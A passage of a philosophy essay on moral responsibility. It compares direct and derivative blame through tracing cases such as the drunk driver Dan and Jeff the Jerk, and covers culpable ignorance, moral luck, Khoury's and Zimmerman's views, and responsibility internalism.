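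Her silence has a shorter route to the death than the timer does, since a single word from her would have prevented it, while the timer works through a machine six hours later. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, she is still more to blame for setting the timer. If doing harm is no worse, she is equally to blame in both cases. Either way, she doesn't deserve more blame for the case with the shorter route. Doing harm may well be worse than allowing it, but whether she does or allows harm is a separate question from whether her control is direct or indirect.

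An opponent could try to make the two distinctions match by defining people as *doing* harm only if no one else's action comes between them and the harm, and as merely enabling it otherwise. Then the courier kills Walter, and Agnes enables him to. But this definition leaves us no reason to think that enabling is less bad, since Agnes is no less to blame for having used an innocent man to kill her uncle. If the courier knew what was in the bottle and chose to deliver it anyway, some of the blame might well shift to him. That shift would have to come from his knowledge and his choice, because the route from Agnes's act to Walter's death would be no longer than before.

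## Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

The standard theory of responsibility holds that people are directly responsible for some of what they do, and derivatively, or indirectly, responsible for other things because they are responsible for something earlier. Philosophers accept this division even when they disagree about almost everything else to do with free will. They accept it mainly because it explains why drunk drivers are to blame for hitting people. So the argument that responsibility has no direct and indirect forms conflicts with a well-established theory, unless the division serves some purpose other than setting how much blame people deserve.

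### The drunk driver

*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) starts from two excuses that almost everyone accepts when they are true: "I couldn't help it", and "I didn't know that would happen, and nobody could have expected me to". The control condition and the knowledge condition explain why these are good excuses.

Their example is Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are so poor. They assume that when he hit the pedestrian, Dan lacked whatever kind of control blame requires. The control condition therefore seems to excuse him, but hardly anyone thinks he should be excused.

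Earlier in the evening, Dan did control whether he got drunk. Tracing explains his blame for the accident by going back to that choice. But that control is not enough. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, imagines a driver whose iced tea someone has secretly spiked. The driver controlled whether he drank the tea, and drinking it led to the accident, but he is not to blame because he had no reason to think the tea would make him drunk. So tracing also requires that Dan knew, or was in a position to know, that getting drunk might well lead to his driving home drunk and hitting someone. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is easy to establish, since everyone knows or should know how alcohol affects driving.

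Tracing blame back to an earlier choice may be a little harder than some accounts suggest. Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, points out that people can foresee being unfit to drive without foreseeing that they will drive anyway. If Dan came by car and had no other way home, he should have foreseen both. If he came by bus and, once drunk, took a friend's keys from the table, it is less clear that he should have foreseen driving.

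American law takes a similar approach. Agule describes a 1976 case in which a hit-and-run driver said his prescribed medicine had incapacitated him. The Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled that he could have a defence if the medicine had made him temporarily insane and he neither knew nor had good reason to know that it would. The Model Penal Code, an advisory guide for legislatures and courts, also allows intoxication to excuse a crime in this way only if the defendant did not bring it on himself.

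Most real drunk drivers are a poor test of the theory because they are less impaired than Dan. Agule cites Douglas Husak's observation that drink often impairs the capacity to reason but rarely destroys it. A driver who can still respond to some reasons is at least partly to blame for how he drives, even without tracing. Our confidence that Dan is to blame may come partly from our experience of such drivers.

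Tracing also applies to people who delegate. If Ruth boards her flight knowing that her son has been forgetting the tablet, we can trace her blame for what happened on Thursday back to her decision to rely on him again.

### Jeff the Jerk

Tracing works only if the person had both control and enough foresight at some earlier time. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many of the cases that seem to call for tracing do not meet this requirement. His best-known example, which Fischer and Tognazzini quote at length, is about a man called Jeff.

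Jeff is a middle-aged middle manager at a company in the American Midwest. He is rude and inconsiderate, and he never thinks about it. People seldom dare to react badly because he is large and a little frightening, and when they do, he blames their own shortcomings. One afternoon his superiors tell him to lay off a group of long-time employees, and he does it in a thoroughly insensitive way.

Jeff became like this on purpose. At fifteen, he wanted more success with girls and noticed that the boys who got their attention were jerks. He thought hard about whether to copy them, because his friends might laugh at him and it would be humiliating if the girls found out. He decided to do it, and in less than a school year he was a real jerk. His parents assumed that he was being a typical teenager and largely left him alone. The girls were impressed, although this may have been because of a growth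 spurt. It never occurred to him that he would one day lay people off in a despicable way, and nobody could reasonably have expected a boy of his age to think of it.

Vargas expects readers to judge that Jeff is to blame for how he treated the employees, that by then he lacked the necessary control because of his character, and that he could not have foreseen the episode when he chose that character. If blame always requires control and foresight, either at the time or earlier, these judgements cannot all be right. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

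Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacked control. Someone who acts without reflection may still be able to act otherwise, and we normally assume that even a dedicated jerk could behave better. They are probably right about most actual jerks. But the example can be made more extreme. Shabo suggests thinking of Jeff as ethically disabled, meaning he can no longer appreciate the force of a broad range of moral reasons. Fischer and Tognazzini grant for the sake of argument that Jeff lacked control, and base their main reply on what he could foresee.

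They point out that we can describe the outcome more or less specifically:

1. Jeff fires those particular employees on that day in that manner.
2. Jeff fires some employees somewhere, in a despicable manner, because of his jerky character.
3. Jeff treats some people poorly at some time because of his jerky character.

At fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen the first two outcomes, but he could have foreseen the third, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is all that tracing requires. Similarly, Dan did not need to foresee which pedestrian he would hit. Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thought he was becoming cool, not a jerk. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly as a result, whatever he called the change.

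Describing outcomes this broadly risks making people responsible for far too much. Everyone can foresee, for example, that they will inadvertently offend somebody some day. Fischer and Tognazzini accept in a note that people may well be responsible for such offences, but deny that it follows that they are *blameworthy* for them, and leave open how much foresight blameworthiness requires. This is a large concession, because Jeff's case is troubling due to his seeming to deserve blame, and we still need to know whether foreseeing the third outcome is enough for that.

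Fischer and Tognazzini deal with Vargas's other cases one at a time. Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his small niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. They think he should have known that he might drop her, even though he could not have known that he would. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, freezes in terror as an alligator goes for her two-year-old son. If she was paralysed, they think she is not to blame. If we insist that she is, they say it must be because she took a toddler to a Florida park without finding out about the wildlife. These answers are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if they followed from a general account of what people have to foresee.

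### How much foresight blame requires

In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe tries to provide that general account. He requires only a reasonable belief, not knowledge, and the person need not have it consciously in mind. A husband who hurriedly tells his wife something false is not excused because he didn't pause to think of it as a lie. The person also needs to believe only that a bad result *might* follow, not that it *will*.

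The worse a result would be, the less likely it has to be before someone ought to consider it. Timpe imagines two jugglers in a busy train station who are equally likely to drop something. Alvin is juggling expensive watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha is juggling glass vials of mustard gas. Bertha ought to think much harder about the possibility of dropping one. Similarly, a political leader who approves armed drones should consider failures that would be unlikely enough for a university department to ignore when installing automatic lights.

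Timpe's condition can be met in any of three ways:

- When the person acts, she has a reasonable belief about whether the act is right or wrong, or is to blame for not having one.
- At some earlier time, she freely did something that led to the act. She then had reasonable beliefs that it might do so and about whether the act would be right or wrong, or was to blame for lacking them.
- She was blamelessly ignorant, but she would have done the same thing if she had known everything relevant.

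If young Jeff would have changed his mind had he realized where his plan was leading, he meets the condition in the second way. Even fifteen-year-olds know that it is wrong to degrade people, and he had every reason to believe that becoming a jerk might lead him to do it. If he would have gone ahead regardless, he meets the condition in the third way.

The third way is the least convincing. Timpe takes it from Thomas Aquinas's example of a man who intends to kill his enemy, shoots at what he thinks is a deer and kills the enemy by accident. Timpe thinks that the man's ignorance is no excuse, because he would have shot even if he had known it was his enemy. But we can blame him for planning a murder without blaming him for this death, which he did not know he was causing. In *Indirectly Free Actions, Libertarianism, and Resultant Moral Luck*, Hartman (2018) adopts a version of Timpe's condition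 that leaves this part out. Jeff's case does not need the third way if he had the beliefs Timpe attributes to him.

Timpe also worries that his account may be circular. It refers to blameworthy ignorance, and if we explain why that ignorance is blameworthy by tracing, we seem to be using tracing to explain tracing. He suggests that ignorance might instead be blameworthy when most people in similar circumstances would have known better. Hartman doesn't think the account is circular, because we can trace blame for the later act to the ignorance, and blame for the ignorance to an earlier failure to find out. This seems right as long as the chain ends with something the person did wrong without the excuse of ignorance. The philosopher Carl Ginet, whose version Timpe discusses, ensures this by requiring that the person knew the earliest act in the chain would or might lead to the next.

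### A character nobody chose

Shabo thinks Fischer and Tognazzini may be right about Jeff, but only because Jeff *decided* to become a jerk. Most people with bad characters never decided to have them. Shabo therefore offers the case of Greg, whose company has asked him to recommend which of its 1,200 jobs to cut. Greg could defend the staff and lose his bonus, or recommend just enough cuts to satisfy his superiors. Instead, he searches out every possible cut, including six that even his superiors hesitate over, in the hope of a slightly larger bonus.

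Greg would be directly to blame if he were merely greedy, but he has also lost the ability to treat the interests of people he considers beneath him as reasons to act. The loss began when he changed schools in seventh grade and, feeling insecure, started to copy the mannerisms of the dominant children without deciding to. He made snide remarks, got approval for them and made more. By the end of college he had mostly stopped, but he still divided the world into big shots and nobodies. In his first job he consciously imitated his polished, aloof superiors and became preoccupied with money.

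Shabo goes through twelve points in this history and finds none at which Greg should have recognized a risk that he would one day impose needless hardship on people out of indifference. At school, he could have known that he was being unkind, and perhaps that he might become an unpleasant person to work for, but knowing this is far from foreseeing what he would do to those six people.

Shabo thinks Greg is still to blame, and defends this by comparing him with a near-double, Greg\*. Greg\* had almost the same upbringing, but a few people disapproved of his smugness, and he became a little less smug. He grew up callous but not disabled, so when he recommends the same cuts he is directly to blame. He also seems at fault for becoming so callous. He could not have foreseen it, but at every stage he ignored reasons to change that he could see at the time. If that is enough to make Greg\* to blame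 for his character, it is hard to say why Greg, who did much the same things, is not to blame for his.

Shabo's compromise requires foresight only when the history of a harm includes what he calls a pivotal time, when someone does a type of act that carries a recognizable risk of leaving them without a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. Drinking alcohol with no plan for getting home is an example. Drinking spiked tea is another, so the driver who had no idea about the alcohol is excused because he lacked the required foresight. Greg's history has no pivotal time, and his blame can build up gradually from years of ignoring warning signs. Oddly, Jeff's history has none either. He had years to change his mind after deciding to become a jerk, so on Shabo's view his blame never depended on what he could foresee at fifteen.

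Hartman replies that Greg did have enough foresight. Greg noticed a clear pattern in his own behaviour and very probably believed, even if he never thought about it, that it would continue unless he did something. Even without that belief, he would still be to blame, though less so, because he chose to imitate greedy superiors and could see how they treated people.

This answer depends on treating "I will go on being obnoxious" as close enough to "I might do people serious harm". Shabo has already accepted that Greg could foresee something like the first, but denies that this amounts to foreseeing the second. They therefore disagree about how general foresight can be and still support blame, a question Fischer and Tognazzini left open. More detail about Greg's schooldays will not settle it. Shabo concedes that Greg may deserve less blame than if the outcome had been foreseeable. That is plausible,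 and it makes the dispute less stark, because foresight can then affect how much Greg is to blame as well as whether he is.

The compromise also distinguishes between losing control all at once through delegation and losing it gradually. Boarding a long flight is a pivotal time for Ruth, so she is to blame for what happens to the dog only if she could have foreseen it. But a manager might check her assistant's accounts a little less each year, until she can no longer understand them. There may be no single moment when she should have seen that she was giving up her last chance to catch a serious mistake. On Shabo's view, she could still be to blame for missing such a mistake if she had noticed her skills fading and had good reason to keep them up.

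### Conditions for derivative blame

Dan lost control of his body and Greg lost his sensitivity to reasons, but in another common kind of case, the person lacks knowledge. Holly Smith analyzes such cases in a 1983 paper on culpable ignorance, which Timpe quotes. The person first performs a "benighting act", in which they damage their own knowledge or fail to improve it. The resulting ignorance then leads them to do wrong, which Smith calls an "unwitting wrongful act". When Tom served walnut oil to a guest with a nut allergy, his benighting act was not reading the label, and his unwitting wrongful act was dressing the salad.

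Montminy's *Derivative culpability* (2018) develops an account that covers more than ignorance. The undesirable outcome can be a harmful incompetent act, such as Dan's driving, a harmful unwitting act, such as Tom's dressing the salad, or a harmful event, such as the guest's allergic reaction. The account is neutral about what makes someone *directly* culpable and about disputed questions in normative ethics. This is useful because people can disagree about why Tom should have read the label and still agree about what he is to blame for once he failed to.

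A simple rule for all such cases would be that people are derivatively to blame for an outcome if they freely did something earlier that led to it, and they could have foreseen that it might. This rule is too broad in several ways.

Suppose that the label on Tom's bottle had a misprint and said nothing about walnuts. He was still at fault for not reading it, and it was still foreseeable that someone who ignores labels might poison a guest. But reading the label would not have helped, so he doesn't seem to be to blame for the guest's night in hospital. The harm has to depend on the fault. Robert Kane, as Hartman reports, has a similar requirement for character, which is that the person would not have turned out that way without their earlier free acts. (The case of the poisoned lake is a reason not to apply this too strictly.)

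Dependence is not sufficient either. Hartman imagines Jan, who works at becoming courageous because she admires courage. Much later, she becomes someone who cannot help committing murder in certain situations, and her courage helps make her capable of it. Her early acts of bravery contributed to the murder, but they should not add to her blame for it. Hartman proposes that earlier acts count only if they sufficiently resemble the later disposition, so any violent or greedy acts would count against Jan, but her brave ones would not.

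The most important correction is that the earlier act must itself have been blameworthy. Agule describes a patient who insults the nurses while coming round from a powerful anaesthetic after a desperately needed operation. The patient had control over whether to have the anaesthetic and knew there was a good chance of behaving badly afterwards, but it would be absurd to blame the patient. Agule also adapts a case of Derek Parfit's in which an armed robber threatens a woman's children to make her open a safe. She takes a drug that makes her irrational, so that threats will no longer work on her, and the robber gives up and leaves. Before the drug wears off, she deliberately hurts her children. She seems terribly unlucky, but not blameworthy.

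Agule calls these Odysseus cases, after the hero who had his men tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. Agule thinks they are a reason to reject tracing. On Fischer and Ravizza's version of tracing, a person is responsible for later conduct if they responded to reasons at the earlier time and could reasonably be expected to know what might follow. The patient meets both conditions, so on this view the patient is responsible for the insults. Agule argues that anyone who is responsible for wrongdoing, as their own action, is blameworthy.

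Fischer and Tognazzini could deny this last step, because they distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. They could say that the patient is responsible for the insults but not to blame for them, since there was nothing wrong with having the operation. This is a good reply, but if derivative blame always depends on earlier blame, we can use tracing only to identify what else an already blameworthy person is to blame for.

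### Explanation or a separate kind of blame

We can test whether derivative blame differs from direct blame by returning to Agnes and her uncle Walter. In one version, she decides at noon to stab him and does so at six o'clock with a clear head. In another, she takes a pill at noon that will send her into a violent frenzy at six, when she has arranged to be alone with him. She carries an antidote that she could take at any time before then. She knows that each plan has the same chance of working, and she would have been equally willing to carry out either.

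In the first version, Agnes is directly responsible for the stabbing. In the second, she has no control by the time she attacks, so her responsibility for the attack is entirely derivative. Yet it would be very strange to think less badly of her because she used herself as the weapon. Even in the first version, her responsibility for Walter's *death* is derivative. If blame were lighter just because it was derivative, every killer would deserve only lighter blame for the victim's death.

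Perhaps derivative blame instead adds something. Dan is to blame for getting drunk when he had no other way home. Is he also to blame for the death, over and above that? Imagine that another guest, Leo, drank just as much and drove just as badly down the same road a minute later, but met nobody. If Dan deserves more blame than Leo, luck has made the difference, and philosophers call this resultant moral luck. On Zimmerman's view, Dan is to blame for more things than Leo but is no more blameworthy. Hartman accepts that this is a consistent position for people who believe in derivative responsibility, but he thinks that Dan would deserve more blame overall. (Andrew Khoury and Matt King would do without tracing altogether, and Khoury denies that people are to blame for consequences at all.)

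Hartman argues by analogy, using three people who get into their cars equally angry. The first person's car doesn't start. The second drives recklessly and gets home safely, and the third drives just as recklessly and kills a pedestrian. Many philosophers agree that the second person is more to blame than the first, although only luck in her circumstances gave her the chance to drive. Hartman says that if luck can make the second more to blame than the first, it can also make the third more to blame than the second, since the second and third could both have avoided the risk by not driving. The analogy is imperfect because the first two people acted differently, while the second and third differ only in whether they hit someone.

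We don't have to settle this, because the same puzzle arises for sober drivers. If two of them deliberately run a red light and only one hits somebody, we can ask whether she deserves more blame, and the answer should be the same as for Dan and Leo. Any extra blame comes from the death, not from Dan's drunkenness or the need to trace his responsibility back to the party.

Agule identifies another way tracing might add blame. Without tracing, Dan is responsible for the drinking as an action, and for the driving and the death as its consequences. Tracing also makes him responsible for the driving as an action and for the death as a consequence of the driving, so both are counted twice. Agule leaves open whether this means more blame, but it is hard to see why it should. Suppose a woman leaves a lorry on a hill without the handbrake on, for as trivial a reason as Dan had for drinking and with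 the same knowledge of the same risk, and the lorry kills a pedestrian. The lorry's rolling downhill is not an action, so nothing is counted twice. By the time he drove, Dan had no more control over his driving than she had over the rolling lorry, and he seems no more to blame than she is.

Hartman also thinks that the *degree* of derivative blame depends on how far people have made themselves what they are. He discusses Chuck, a character of Alfred Mele's who spends years stifling his feelings of guilt until he is one act away from being unable to resist murder in certain circumstances. God then creates an exact duplicate, Instant Chuck, with false memories of the same past. Both perform the final act and later murder someone. Hartman judges that Chuck is more to blame for the murder he commits than Instant Chuck is for his, because more of Chuck's character was his own doing. One could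 reply that they are equally to blame for the murders, but that Chuck is also to blame for years of earlier wrongdoing. Even if Hartman is right, his principle gives us no reason to think that derivative blame differs in amount from direct blame, because it comes from Timothy O'Connor, who applies it to *directly* free actions.

Whether someone is to blame can depend on an earlier fault. Dan is to blame and the man with the spiked tea is not, because of what each did and knew before he got into the car. This difference explains why only Dan meets the conditions for blame, but it gives us no reason to think he deserves more or less blame than a sober driver who ran the same risk. Similarly, a person who owes fifty pounds owes the same amount whether it is for a loan or a broken window.

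Most of these authors therefore need only the claim that blame for one thing explains blame for another. Fischer and Tognazzini, and Timpe, want to show how people can be responsible for acts even though they did not meet the usual conditions for responsibility at the time. Vargas doubts that they can always show this, but he is questioning whether people are responsible, not how much derivative blame weighs. Montminy asks when someone is derivatively culpable, which also doesn't require that such people deserve more blame or less. Shabo allows that Greg may deserve less blame, but his reason is that the harm was unforeseeable. Hartman's argument requires that luck in outcomes increase blame, but it would do so for sober drivers too. Only the view that Agule attacks requires a real normative difference, because on that view tracing can by itself make a previously blameless person blameworthy.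 The case of the patient who insulted the nurses is a good reason to reject that view.

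## The view that people are responsible only for what they directly control

One way to deny that responsibility has both a direct and an indirect form is to say that directness makes no difference to blame, which was the point of comparing Agnes's three poisonings. Another is to say that all responsibility is direct, so people are to blame for what they decide, intend or try to do, and never for the results.

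This view gives people who delegate no advantage over anyone else. It implies that Agnes is not to blame for Walter's death, whether she sends the poisoned bottle by courier or pours the poison herself. In both cases she is to blame for trying to kill him, and defenders of the view think this makes her just as blameworthy as we took her to be.

### Moving the blame back

Khoury (2012) defends a view of this kind in *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences*, as does a chapter with the same title in Khoury's dissertation, *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will* (2011). People who believe in tracing hold that Dan is to blame for killing the pedestrian because of his earlier drinking. Khoury argues that Dan is to blame only for the drinking, but that he deserves just as much blame as we thought.

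Khoury finds drunk drivers awkward examples because the two conditions for blame, control and foreseeability, can change in opposite directions as the evening goes on. Dan has full control at his first drink, when an accident is hard to foresee, but less control by his fifth, when an accident is easier to foresee. Khoury therefore offers a clearer case. Ernie knowingly takes a pill that makes him feel wonderful, leaves his judgement intact and will put him into a deep sleep a couple of hours later. He drives home from a party, unreasonably confident that he will get there in time, and falls asleep at the wheel. The car happens to stay on the road for a few minutes, then veers into a playground and kills a child. Bert's evening goes the same way, except that someone slipped the pill into his drink and he had no reason to suspect it.

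Both men were asleep when the child died, so nothing they did at that moment can explain why only Ernie is to blame. Khoury argues that Ernie is to blame because, while still awake, he chose to drive although he knew what the pill would do. That choice is the only thing we can reasonably criticize him for.

Matt King also tries to do without tracing, in *Traction without Tracing* (2014). According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), King argues that recklessness or negligence can fully explain why people are responsible in the cases that seem to require tracing. Reckless people knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent people fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. Dan was reckless to go on drinking at the party if it crossed his mind that he would have to drive home, and negligent if it didn't. Both are ordinary faults, and he was sober enough at the time to be blamed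 for them. This leaves open whether he is also to blame for the death, since people can agree that Dan was reckless whether or not they think anyone can be blamed for consequences.

Negligence is the harder half of the proposal, and King's subtitle describes his solution as only partial. In an earlier paper, *The Problem with Negligence* (2009), King argued that negligence is so similar to inadvertence that negligent people are not responsible for the harms they produce. If he is right, showing that someone was negligent suggests that they are not to blame for a harm, so it cannot explain why they are.

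Flummer replies that neither King nor Khoury has shown that a theory of responsibility can do without tracing. Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, goes further, arguing that certain kinds of negligence show that any adequate theory based on control needs it. For example, a pharmacist who stays up most of the night playing cards might misread a prescription in the morning. She doesn't notice the mistake, and at that moment she has no way to correct it. If she is to blame for misreading the prescription, a theory that requires control has to trace her blame back to her decision to stay up. King or Khoury could answer that she is to blame only for staying up when she knew she had to dispense medicines the next day. The disagreement would then be mainly about whether people can be to blame for the later results of what they directly controlled, which Khoury's main argument denies, rather than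 about tracing itself.

Moving the blame back is easy in Ernie's case, because driving after taking that pill was already very bad, but it is harder with Jeff the Jerk. Jeff seems to deserve a lot of blame for how he treated the employees, while a fifteen-year-old who decides to be obnoxious to impress girls seems to deserve only a little. Moving all of the blame to the teenager would make his decision look far worse than it was. Khoury has another option, because he ties responsibility to the quality of a person's will, which includes their motives, what they believe about the act and what they ought to have believed. Jeff's will was callous on the afternoon of the layoffs, so he could be directly to blame for that. But someone who thinks Jeff had lost the control that blame requires cannot say this, and has to accept that Jeff is less blameworthy than he seems.

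### Khoury's argument about consequences

Khoury's argument has two premises:

1. People can be blameworthy only for the things that make them blameworthy.
2. The consequences of people's acts never make them blameworthy.

It follows that nobody is blameworthy for the consequences of what they do. Khoury thinks the first premise is close to true by definition, and defends the second with cases in which how blameworthy a person is doesn't match the consequences of what they did.

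The best of these comes from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Ender, a student at a military academy, commands a fleet in what he believes is a simulated battle for his final exam. He wins by destroying the enemy's planet, then learns that the ships were real and that he has wiped out a species. If he reasonably believed it was a game, he is not to blame for genocide, though he might be to blame for playing brutally. Khoury then reverses the case, so that Ender reasonably believes the battle is real but it turns out to be a simulation. Nobody dies, but he seems just as blameworthy as if he had knowingly destroyed a real planet.

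Simkulet (2015), in *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility*, makes a similar comparison. A recovering alcoholic keeps a bottle of poisoned wine in his study as a reminder that alcohol is poison. He tells a visiting cousin to make himself at home, forgetting about the bottle, and the cousin drinks from it. Another man poisons a bottle and hides it where his alcoholic cousin may find it, thinking that the cousin will deserve what he gets. The cousins drink the same thing, but only the second host seems seriously to blame. (One might think the first was careless to keep poisoned wine in the house at all.)

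These cases show that a bad consequence is not enough for blame, and the simulated genocide suggests that it is not necessary either. A bad consequence could still contribute to blame, just as striking a match can start a fire even though not every struck match does and fires can start in other ways. An opponent can say that harm adds to blame when the person could have expected it. Ender could not have expected to kill anyone in the original story, so the story is not a counterexample to that claim.

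Khoury considers this reply and calls it ad hoc. He thinks its only attraction is that it saves our intuition that people are to blame for consequences. He also thinks that when an expected harm occurs, the person is blameworthy because they could have expected it. But anyone who accepts the knowledge condition already has a reason to treat foreseeable and unforeseeable harms differently. The reply would be ad hoc only if we already knew that harms never count toward blame.

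The first premise is also more contentious than it looks. If it is true by definition, then derivative blame was never possible, and it is hard to believe that so many philosophers have misunderstood the word "blameworthy".

Khoury's better defence of both premises appeals to luck. Suppose someone shoots at a victim and misses because a bird flies into the path of the bullet. It seems unfair that the bird should make the shooter any less to blame. Khoury thinks that, for the same reason, it should not affect what the shooter is to blame for. Anyone who denies that luck in outcomes can ever affect blame has a good reason to accept his conclusion. But he gives people like Hartman, who think that Dan deserves more blame than a drunk driver who got home safely, no independent reason to change their minds.

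The conclusion is a little less startling given Donald Davidson's view that describing an action by its effects still picks out the same event. If I flick a switch and thereby alert a prowler, my alerting the prowler is the same event as my flicking the switch. Khoury is sympathetic to this view and says that I could be to blame for alerting the prowler but not for the fact that a prowler is alerted. Likewise, Agnes could be to blame for killing Walter but not for the fact that Walter is dead, which Khoury admits is perhaps odd.

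### How far back the luck goes

If luck cannot affect what people are responsible for, they may not be responsible even for moving their bodies. Simkulet imagines four archers who all want to win a contest and aim with equal care. The first hits the bull's-eye. A bird intercepts the second one's arrow, the third has a muscle spasm and misfires, and the fourth misses because her eyesight has recently deteriorated and she had no way of knowing. Simkulet thinks all four are equally responsible for what they did. Since the spasm could have happened to the winner, she earns no moral credit for firing the arrow. All four share an act of will, and Simkulet concludes that people are responsible only for acts of will.

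Simkulet allows talk of derivative responsibility but says it "is not moral responsibility at all". In one example, a police officer, Susan, fires her pistol into the air on New Year's Eve, fully aware of the danger, and hits her neighbour. Susan is morally responsible for choosing to fire and derivatively responsible for shooting the neighbour, because her choice caused the shooting. According to Simkulet, derivative responsibility is a by-product that makes no difference to how much praise or blame anyone deserves.

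How much a person is to blame then has to depend on how likely they think an outcome is and whether they hope for it. Simkulet compares hunters who shoot at something in the undergrowth. If both hope for a deer, one who thinks there is a fifty per cent chance that it is a person is more blameworthy than one who thinks the chance is one per cent. Of two hunters who put the chance at one per cent, one who hopes it is a person is more blameworthy than one who hopes for a deer. This seems right, and it also applies to delegation. If Ruth thought her son was nearly certain to forget the dog's tablet, she was more to blame for relying on him than if she only thought he might.

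Simkulet limits responsibility to the will on the grounds that it is the only thing over which we have complete control. This conflates two distinctions that Zimmerman (2006) keeps apart in *Moral Luck*. He thinks H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross went wrong partly because they failed to distinguish partial from complete control, and direct from indirect control. The archers may have direct control over their acts of will, but they do not have complete control if that means controlling everything those acts depend on. A phone call from home could have kept any of them out of the contest, and then she would not have willed anything.

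Thomas Nagel saw this problem in the 1970s, and Khoury, in the handbook chapter *Moral Luck*, describes how it develops. If we hold people responsible for their intentions rather than for consequences, those intentions still depend on the circumstances they happen to face. A judge who would accept a bribe may never be offered one. If we hold people responsible for their character instead, that depends on genes and upbringing. There may then be nothing left for which people can be responsible. Many philosophers therefore exclude only some kinds of luck, and most of them deny that luck in outcomes affects responsibility but accept that luck in how a person's character was formed does. Simkulet limits responsibility to the will, and argues that luck in circumstances only affects how many opportunities people have to act well or badly. That limit is reasonable, but the importance of complete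 control is not enough to justify it.

### Scope and degree

Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and degree of responsibility is one way to blame people for consequences without letting luck make anyone more blameworthy. A murderer whose bullet kills the victim and a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a bird instead may have had the same motive, taken the same aim and run the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that one can say only the first is responsible for a death, but both are equally blameworthy.

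In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), which Khoury quotes, Zimmerman writes that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". He makes a related point about reasons in his 2006 paper. If I have a reason to give you pleasure, I also have a reason to buy you a present, and a reason to do each of the things involved in buying it, such as finding my keys. The first reason is direct and the others are indirect. If the shop were next door, I would have fewer indirect reasons, but just as much reason to please you. Zimmerman calls indirect reasons "essentially empty", and says the same about goods that are good only as a means to something else.

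Indirect blame works the same way on this approach. If Agnes is to blame for deciding to kill Walter, for pouring the poison, for the poison reaching his stomach and for his death, we should not add these four things up. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a long chain of steps must make a person either much more or much less blameworthy.

Simkulet and Khoury both object to Zimmerman's appeal to scope, for opposite reasons. Simkulet thinks that scope only serves to reconcile the theory with the loose way people talk, and adds nothing of value. Khoury thinks that scope matters too much to depend on luck. He argues that to say someone is to blame for a death is to say that the death makes them blameworthy, which is either true or false. But that reading of "to blame for" restates Khoury's first premise. Zimmerman can say that each shooter's attempt makes him blameworthy, and that the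 death is one of the things the successful shooter is to blame for because it came from his attempt in the right way. This sounds like what people ordinarily mean, since I am to blame for a vase I broke whether or not anyone thinks worse of me because it broke.

To ensure that luck never affects the degree of blame, Zimmerman also holds that people are responsible because of what they *would* have freely done if luck had not intervened. On this view, a judge whom nobody tried to bribe may be just as blameworthy as one who took a bribe. Khoury points out that for nearly any act, good or bad, there are some circumstances in which a given person would have freely done it, so everyone seems to be both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. One can use the distinction between scope and degree without accepting this part of Zimmerman's view.

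### Responsibility internalism

*Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas, 2023) defends the general thesis behind these views, that people's responsibility depends only on factors internal to them. The argument starts from three main conditions for responsibility that philosophers have proposed: the control condition, the knowledge condition and the requirement that the person caused the thing in question.

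Demirtas then argues that causing things makes no difference to moral responsibility, and that the other two conditions depend only on what is internal to the person. If these three conditions are the only ones, internalism follows. Demirtas accepts that the list is not quite complete, because motives and intentions matter too. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, charges children a fair price only because a bad reputation would hurt business. The shopkeeper would deserve more praise for doing it because it was right. But motives are internal, so adding them to the list does not weaken the argument.

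Deciding to do something may be part of what causes it, so the claim about causing needs some care. Demirtas uses "causal responsibility" only for what happens outside the mind. Suppose Suzy pushes open a door and knocks over Billy, who was behind it. On the view discussed here, she can be morally responsible for her decision to push, which is internal, but not for the door's movement or Billy's fall. Demirtas also argues that moral responsibility is not proportionate to causal contribution, but thinks the idea that it is proportionate is at least coherent, because causation comes in degrees. Someone might agree with Demirtas because of cases like that of Agnes's courier, who contributes a good deal to Walter's death without being to blame for it.

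Among the other conditions, knowledge is partly external, because nobody can know something false. But blame does not always require knowledge, since a true belief can be enough, as in Dorfman's arsenic case, and so can a false one, as in Ender's. Whether a person *should* have known something is less clearly internal. Suppose Tom has a bottle in front of him with a warning on the label. The label may seem to help explain why he should have known about the walnuts, but an internalist would have to say that what matters is his reason to look, given what he already believed.

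Control seems to depend even more on things outside the agent, since Sam's control over the mayor's death depended on a working gun. In *The objects of moral responsibility*, Khoury answers that control matters only for the act of will. He describes a series of cases in which Lee sets out to kill. In the last case, Lee has recently become a brain in a vat and only seems to himself to be acting. Khoury thinks Lee is equally blameworthy in every case if his mind is the same, even though in the last case he controls nothing outside his mind. Responsibility may still require the guidance control that Fischer and Ravizza describe, but only over the act of will.

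Michelle Ciurria takes the opposite side in *Moral Responsibility Ain't Just in the Head* (2015), arguing that people's responsibility depends partly on their circumstances. This challenges internalism, but it would not by itself show that people can be blamed for the consequences of what they do. For example, the pressure someone was under when she hired a careless assistant is external to her and may well affect how much we should blame her. But that pressure existed before she hired the assistant, and the harm came afterwards. An externalist about pressure could still agree with Khoury that the harm makes no difference to how much she is to blame.

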